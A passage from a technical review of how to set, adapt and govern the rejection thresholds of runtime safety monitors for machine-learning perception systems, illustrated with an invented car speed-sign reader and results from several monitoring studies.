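Each test mixed ordinary images with images from one threat, the target, and the monitor had to reject the network's wrong outputs. The researchers tuned each threshold on four sets of images, which stand for different amounts of foresight:

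| Tuning images | What the developers know |
|---|---|
| Ordinary images only | Nothing about possible threats |
| Ordinary images and the target threat | Exactly what will go wrong |
| Ordinary images and the other eight threats | Many things that could go wrong, but not the one that will |
| Ordinary images and all nine threats | A long list that includes the right one |

Dang and colleagues tested each rule for choosing the threshold in 864 runs. In 116 of the F1 runs, the monitor rejected everything. They attribute this to the unequal numbers of errors and correct outputs in the tuning data. For example, if 80 per cent of the tuning outputs are wrong, a monitor that rejects everything has an F1 of 0.89, which is hard to beat. They therefore used the geometric mean, and F1 on balanced data, for the main comparison.

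Thresholds tuned on ordinary images and the target threat did best, and Dang and colleagues conclude that developers can't expect comparable results without knowing the threat in advance. When the tuning data also contained the other eight threats, including the target threat made no significant difference, because its examples were too small a share of the data.

Adding a varied collection of other threats was not a good substitute for knowing the target. It helped when the researchers tuned by balanced F1 but hurt when they tuned by the geometric mean. When they compared the better version of each approach, using ordinary images alone and tuning by the geometric mean gave a better geometric mean in testing and about the same F1. The researchers recommend this option to developers who don't know which threats to expect.

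One of their examples shows how much can depend on the tuning data. It uses a Mahalanobis monitor for a network trained on CIFAR10, an adversarial attack as the target, and thresholds tuned by the geometric mean.

| Tuning images | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images only | 90.9% | 31.9% |
| Ordinary images and the target threat | 87.9% | 28.7% |
| Ordinary images and the other eight threats | 61.3% | 15.7% |

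The score ranks outputs equally well in every row (AUROC 0.848), so the whole difference comes from the threshold. Tuning on ordinary images worked unusually well here, probably because this attack barely changes the picture. The researchers chose this example because its results varied so much, and their overall comparison ranks the tuning sets but doesn't show how large the typical difference is. The images are also far simpler than a road scene.

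### Evidence from newer studies

Studies from 2026 in other fields mostly support the finding that thresholds transfer badly. *VX-One* (2026) withheld one class of attack at a time from a model that classifies network traffic, then tried thresholds from 0.05 to 0.99, and none worked for all the withheld attacks. On five of the seven attacks, the model's median confidence was at least 0.999, so even a threshold of 0.99 would accept more than half of its wrong answers.

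Changing the threshold can't fix a score that fails on new inputs. An early version of the detector in *TERMon* (2026) flagged 0.71 per cent of normal images but only 0.27 per cent of unfamiliar ones. *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families* (2026), a study of malicious circuits hidden in chip designs, notes that lowering the detection threshold may catch more circuits from an unfamiliar family but doesn't improve their ranking. The paper advises developers to calibrate on data as unfamiliar as what they expect in use. Those who expect new variants of known families can mix the families when dividing the data, but those who expect new families should withhold whole families.

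*Data-Efficient Unknown Attack Detection in IoT Networks Using Pretrained Language Models* (2026) turns this advice into a procedure. It treats each known class of attack in turn as unknown, finds the threshold with the best F1 for that class, and averages the results. This may work despite the finding that other threats make poor tuning data. Dang and colleagues suggested that threats from a narrower category might work better, and attacks on one kind of network are much more alike than blur and house numbers. But the average may suit none of the classes. If the best threshold is 0.7 for one class and 0.3 for two others, the average is 0.43.

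Thresholds can also produce too many false alarms without any threat. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Balachandran (2026) used the training portion of the data to set thresholds that would flag 10 per cent of ordinary inputs. Across 96 combinations of models and data, the detectors flagged 19.4 per cent of ordinary inputs from the test portion. Thresholds set on held-out test data gave the intended 10 per cent. Developers can therefore avoid some of this problem by calibrating on separate, recent data. The result also shows that a difference in the data too small for anyone to call a new condition can nearly double the false alarms.

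### Comparing batches with the training data

SafeML, which Koorosh Aslansefat and colleagues introduced in 2020, looks for such differences during operation. Instead of judging one output, it judges a batch:

1. During development, engineers store the distribution of each feature in the training data. For images, a feature is usually a value from one of the network's last layers.
2. In operation, the software collects a batch of new inputs.
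3. It measures the statistical distance between the batch and the training data.
4. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the system alerts an operator or uses a fallback.

One common measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. Suppose 10 per cent of the invented sign reader's training images have a brightness below 0.2, but 40 per cent of a new batch do. The gap at that brightness is 0.30, and the distance is the largest such gap at any brightness.

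The original method didn't specify how large a batch should be or which distance is too great. Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022) addressed both in *Keep your Distance*. They chose the batch size with a power analysis, which calculates how many samples a test needs to reliably detect a difference of a given size. For a classifier of safe, moderate and dangerous driving styles in a simulator, the largest sample size the analysis gave was 91. They added a 30 per cent margin and settled on 120 samples, or four seconds at 30 frames a second.

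The distance threshold was based on how far the classifier's errors lay from the training data. With one classifier, the average Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance was 0.019 for correct outputs and 0.083 for wrong ones. The threshold started at the distance for wrong outputs and was raised in steps of a tenth of a standard deviation, with real and false alarms compared at each step.

For moderate driving, this gave a suitable threshold with all but one of the four distance measures tested, Kolmogorov–Smirnov. For dangerous driving, the balance between real and false alarms was much worse. The test was also lenient, because a batch counted as good if 80 per cent of its outputs were correct and as bad only if every output was wrong. The results therefore don't show what happens when half the outputs are wrong.

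Farhad and colleagues also tried the method on German traffic signs. Their network was 99.73 per cent accurate and made too few errors to study, so they left one class of sign out of training, which lowered accuracy to 97.5 per cent. With enough images, the distance completely separated correct outputs from wrong ones. But most of the errors came from the excluded class, and the comparison used groups of outputs that were either all correct or all wrong. On the road, a few errors would be scattered among many correct readings and would hardly change the distance for the batch.

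In a follow-up, *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate*, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2023) acknowledged that the fixed threshold depended on many design choices. They replaced it with a curve that converts distance into an expected error rate. To fit the curve, they built batches of 50 signs with increasing numbers of misclassified images, some degraded with artificial fog and frost. They rejected batches with an expected error rate above 0.5, a value they describe as arbitrary.

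The table gives their results with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. A false rejection is a rejected batch in which fewer than half of the outputs were wrong.

| Damage to the test images | Batches rejected | False rejections | Bad batches missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frost and fog, as in calibration | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Frost and snow | 14 | 7 | 3 |
| Motion blur and defocus | 13 | 5 | 0 |

These numbers are small, but false rejections appeared only when the damage differed from the damage in the calibration data. In another comparison, which counted batches below 60 per cent accuracy as bad, a tuned version of the old fixed threshold rejected nothing and missed 104 bad batches. The curve missed 15 and wrongly rejected 16. The two results imply different totals of bad batches, so the comparison is rough.

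SafeML therefore still requires developers to choose a threshold, now on distance or expected error rate, as well as a batch size. *Q-SafeML* (2025) lists threshold tuning as a challenge for the method. Collecting a batch also takes time. At 20 signs an hour, the invented sign reader would need two and a half hours to collect 50 signs. Counting frames instead of signs would be quicker, but 120 frames from four seconds of video would be nearly identical.

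Statistical significance doesn't show whether a distance is large enough to matter. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) distinguishes tests of whether two samples differ significantly from measures of how much they differ. To be significant at the 5 per cent level, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance has to exceed about 0.19 with 100 images in each sample, but only 0.006 with 100,000. A change that small may not affect the model at all.

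Engineers can find a more useful cut-off by creating changes on purpose. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a framework called Augur, which introduces controlled changes during development and compares each distance measure with the resulting loss of performance. Some measures gave an early warning, while others rose steadily as performance fell. A cut-off chosen this way ties the alarm to errors, but only for the changes that the engineers thought to create.

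### Thresholds that adjust during operation

Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, corrects a threshold as results come in. It works with the sets of possible answers from conformal prediction and changes the allowed error rate after each output:

New allowed rate = current allowed rate + *γ* × (target rate − *e*)

Here *e* is 1 if the set left out the right answer and 0 otherwise, and *γ* is the step size. The table shows three readings by the invented sign reader, with a target of 0.10 and a step size of 0.05.

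| Reading | Allowed rate before | Set contains the true limit? | Allowed rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | Yes | 0.100 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.105 |
| 2 | 0.105 | No | 0.105 − 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.060 |
| 3 | 0.060 | Yes | 0.060 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.065 |

After the second reading, the method aims to include the true limit 94 per cent of the time instead of 89.5 per cent. The sets get larger, more of them contain several limits, and the monitor rejects more readings. Each error lowers the allowed error rate by 0.045 and each success raises it by 0.005, so nine successes cancel one error. The allowed error rate stays steady over time only if one set in ten is wrong, which is the target.

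This works even if conditions keep changing. After *T* readings, the average error rate differs from the target by at most (*m* + *γ*) ÷ (*γT*), where *m* is the larger of the starting rate and 1 minus that rate. In the example, this bound is 19 ÷ *T*, or 0.019 after 1,000 readings. However, the guarantee covers only the average over time, so all the errors could fall in one foggy hour.

It is also weak when the target error rate is very low. With a target of 5 in 10,000 and a step size of 0.005, a single error pushes the allowed rate below zero. The set then includes every speed limit, and the monitor rejects everything for about 1,800 readings, or 90 hours of driving. A step size of 0.0005 avoids this, but it then takes four million readings to guarantee an average error rate of at most twice the target.

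#### The need for correct answers

The update rule requires the correct answer after each output. This is easy for a model that predicts where another car will be in two seconds, because the answer arrives two seconds later. A speed-sign reader seldom receives the correct answer. If its developers counted every reading as correct unless the driver objected, each error the driver overlooked would raise the allowed rate and make the monitor slightly more lenient.

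Adjusting the threshold without labels, for instance by keeping the share of rejections constant, can miss a rise in errors. Suppose the invented monitor always rejects the lowest-scoring 5 per cent of readings, and dirt on the lens raises the model's error rate from 2 to 10 per cent. Even if every rejection caught an error, half of the errors would get through. They would amount to 5 per cent of all readings, 100 times the error budget, while the rejection rate stayed at its usual 5 per cent.

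#### Monitors that learn from their own decisions

Some detectors also update their stored examples with inputs they receive at runtime. Balachandran studied detectors that store inputs they have classified as unfamiliar and flag new inputs that resemble them. When few or no unfamiliar inputs arrive, such a detector still adds the most unusual of the ordinary ones. It then misclassifies similar ordinary inputs as unfamiliar and adds more of them.

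If *ρ* is the share of the collection that doesn't belong there, the chance that the next addition is also wrong is roughly *a* + *bρ*. For *b* below 1, the share settles at:

*ρ* = *a* ÷ (1 − *b*)

When *a* is 0.045, a slope *b* of 0.5 makes 9 per cent of the examples wrong, while a slope of 0.95 makes 90 per cent wrong. The measured slopes were close to 0.95. When unfamiliar inputs came in bursts and made up at most a tenth of the stream, more than 90 per cent of the collection consisted of ordinary inputs, and the AUROC fell by an average of 0.163.

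Balachandran prevented this by comparing each candidate with a fixed reserve of examples instead of the growing collection. Wrong examples then never exceeded 11.1 per cent. But the cleaner collection didn't improve detection either, so in these experiments there was little reason to update it.

Harmless change and a real problem can produce identical data, so even a carefully designed monitor can't always tell them apart without labels. Suppose a monitor may flag at most 10 per cent of ordinary inputs. Of 1,000 inputs, 950 are ordinary and 50 are dangerous, but the dangerous ones look exactly like the 95 most unusual ordinary ones. Without labels, the monitor can't rule out that all 1,000 are ordinary, in which case it could flag only 100. It can therefore flag at most 100 of these 145 similar inputs, and on average it catches no more than 69 per cent of the dangerous ones. The proof comes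 from a single-author preprint, but it is simple enough to check.

These dangers help explain why European aviation regulators are cautious. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) as saying that its proposed framework for AI deliberately prevents adaptive or continuous learning in safety-related systems. A threshold that reset itself in flight would probably conflict with that aim. The proposal is still at an early stage. Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, reports that EASA opened the proposal to consultation for three months and planned a second one in 2026 to apply the framework to each area of aviation.

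A system can still respond to change without learning on its own. Engineers could approve two or three thresholds in advance, such as one for clear weather and one for rain, and let the car switch between them. They could also run an adaptive rule in the background and treat a large shift in its threshold as a reason to investigate.

### Alarms that people ignore

A threshold that suits the model may still fail because of how people respond. *Gate AI* (2026), a report on a detector of attacks on language models, limited false alarms to 1 per cent. Operators had said that above roughly this level, users tire of the alerts and start to ignore or bypass the detector. This is a developer's account of its own customers, not a controlled study, and the level probably differs between an office and a car.

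Driver inattention can reverse the choice of threshold, as in the invented sign reader that made 200 errors in 10,000 readings. Suppose the car asks the driver to confirm the limit whenever it rejects a reading, and uses the rejected reading if the driver ignores the request. Drivers respond to nine in ten requests at a threshold of 0.90, which produces 1.3 requests an hour, but to only half at 0.99, which produces 4.4.

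| Threshold | Errors caught by the monitor | Errors the driver corrects | Wrong readings the car uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 170 | 153 | 47 |
| 0.99 | 195 | 97.5 | 102.5 |

The stricter threshold now leads to more than twice as many wrong readings on the road. Developers who count only the readings the monitor rejects would not notice the increase. They could avoid the problem by having the car keep to the lower of two possible limits unless the driver responds, though the car would then go slower after every ignored request.

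Operators can also be willing to intervene but unable to do so. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that human intervention offers limited protection when operators lack the information, time or authority to act. For example, a driver who hears an alarm but isn't told which sign triggered it has to look for the sign, which the car may already have passed.

Rejections can overwhelm a fallback if many vehicles need it at once, as happened to Waymo's remote staff in the San Francisco power cut. Suppose 1,000 cars with the invented sign reader refer their rejections to a control centre. At a threshold of 0.90, the centre receives 1,300 requests an hour. If fog raises the rate to 10 an hour for each car in a third of the fleet, the total rises to about 4,200. A software update that raised the threshold to 0.99 on every car would have a similar effect in good weather, producing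 4,400 requests an hour. Raising the threshold may look cautious for one car, but doing so across the fleet can leave all the cars waiting for an answer.

### Keeping a threshold valid in service

Many organisations have no settled procedure for any of this. In the practitioner survey *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), about a fifth of participants didn't monitor their systems, and about half of those had run into problems in operation. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Naveed, Barnett and colleagues reviewed 136 academic and industry publications and report that practitioners typically decide what to monitor from past incidents, intuition or trial and error, and that engineers often have to set alert thresholds by hand. Only about 13 per cent of the publications evaluated a monitoring approach in an industrial setting.

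#### What to record

Only about half of the publications in the review describe a way to log what the monitor sees. For a safety monitor, a useful record of each output would include:

- the input, or enough of it for someone to label later
- the output, its score and the result of every check
- the threshold in force and the versions of the model, monitor and camera software
- the time, place, speed and weather
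- the fallback the system used, how long it took and whether anyone responded.

The log should record scores for accepted outputs as well as rejected ones, so that developers can calculate which outputs a different threshold would have accepted on the same drives.

#### Labels for accepted outputs

Missed errors are harder to notice than rejections because they look like normal operation. To find them, developers have to label some accepted outputs. It takes the least work to start with suspicious ones, such as readings that conflict with the map or with another car's reading of the same sign. Naveed and colleagues describe a similar technique in which engineers run a second model on the same task and look at where the outputs differ.

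Checking only suspicious cases doesn't reveal the total error rate. Suppose the invented fleet logs 100,000 accepted readings, for which the budget allows about 50 missed errors. Of these readings, 1,000 conflict with the map, and people checking all of them find 30 errors. To stay within the budget, the other 99,000 can contain at most 20. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, the developers would need to check a random sample of about 15,000 of those readings and find no errors.

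The labels also have to be very accurate. Naveed and colleagues note that studies relying on expert labels assume the experts are always right. If the people labelling signs make one mistake in 1,000, they will report about 10 false errors in 10,000 readings, twice the error budget. A second person should check every apparent error. The labellers can also miss real errors, so some of the readings they marked correct need a second check too.

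#### When to review the threshold

Some events should trigger a review whatever the statistics show, including an accident, a near miss, a change to the model or camera, and a plan to use the system in new conditions. Other triggers can come from the log:

- The number of missed errors in a labelled sample is higher than chance would explain.
- The rejection rate moves outside its usual range. A fall also needs attention, because the model may have become overconfident.
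- The distance between recent inputs and the training data grows.
- People ignore more alarms or take longer to respond.

Each of these triggers needs its own threshold. Suppose the invented sign reader's developers label 10,000 random readings a month and start a review if they find at least 10 missed errors. If the true rate equals the budget of 5 in 10,000, they will start an unnecessary review in about 3 per cent of months. If the rate doubles, they have a 54 per cent chance of noticing in the first month and about 90 per cent within three. Lowering the trigger to 8 would help them notice the problem sooner but cause more unnecessary reviews.

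A problem in one group may not show up in the totals, so developers should also look at groups separately, such as villages, night driving or one model of camera. *Gate AI* includes a simple check for this. It finds the threshold each data source would need to give the same false-alarm rate, then measures how far these thresholds lie from the common one. A wide spread means a single threshold doesn't suit every source.

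#### Who may change it

EASA's 2026 paper *EASA Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* lists performance monitoring, configuration control and a clear link to the aviation safety assessment among the evidence that an AI system works safely. Configuration control means that nobody changes a part of an approved system without permission and a record. It should cover a monitor's threshold, even though changing the threshold may take only one line of code.

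Who should approve a change depends partly on whether it alters only the cut-off or also the risk limit. If a retrained model needs a cut-off of 0.97 to keep missed errors within the same limit, the engineers responsible for safety can approve it on the test results. If someone wants to allow more missed errors, whoever accepted the original risk should decide. The people who deal with false alarms should be able to ask for a change but not make it alone, because they see every false alarm and almost none of the missed errors. Tightening the cut-off needs approval too, since extra rejections can cause harm or overload the fallback.

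#### What to test again

According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, nobody can presume that evidence for one configuration is still valid after a material change. How much developers have to repeat depends on what has changed:

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| Threshold only | Missed errors, false alarms and the load on the fallback |
| Retrained model | All of the above, as well as calibration, the ranges of internal values and the share of the new model's errors that each check catches |
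| New camera or image processing | The same as for a retrained model, with images from the new equipment |
| Wider operational design domain | The hazard analysis, the error budget and the monitor's performance on labelled data from the added conditions |
| New fallback or fewer staff | Response times, the harm from rejections and whether the threshold is still the best choice |

If only the threshold changes, developers can do much of this by replaying the log. They can then run the new threshold silently alongside the old one in the cars, compare the decisions, and introduce it in a small part of the fleet with a way to switch back. A replay can't show whether drivers will respond to the extra alarms, so developers have to learn that from the first cars that use the new threshold.
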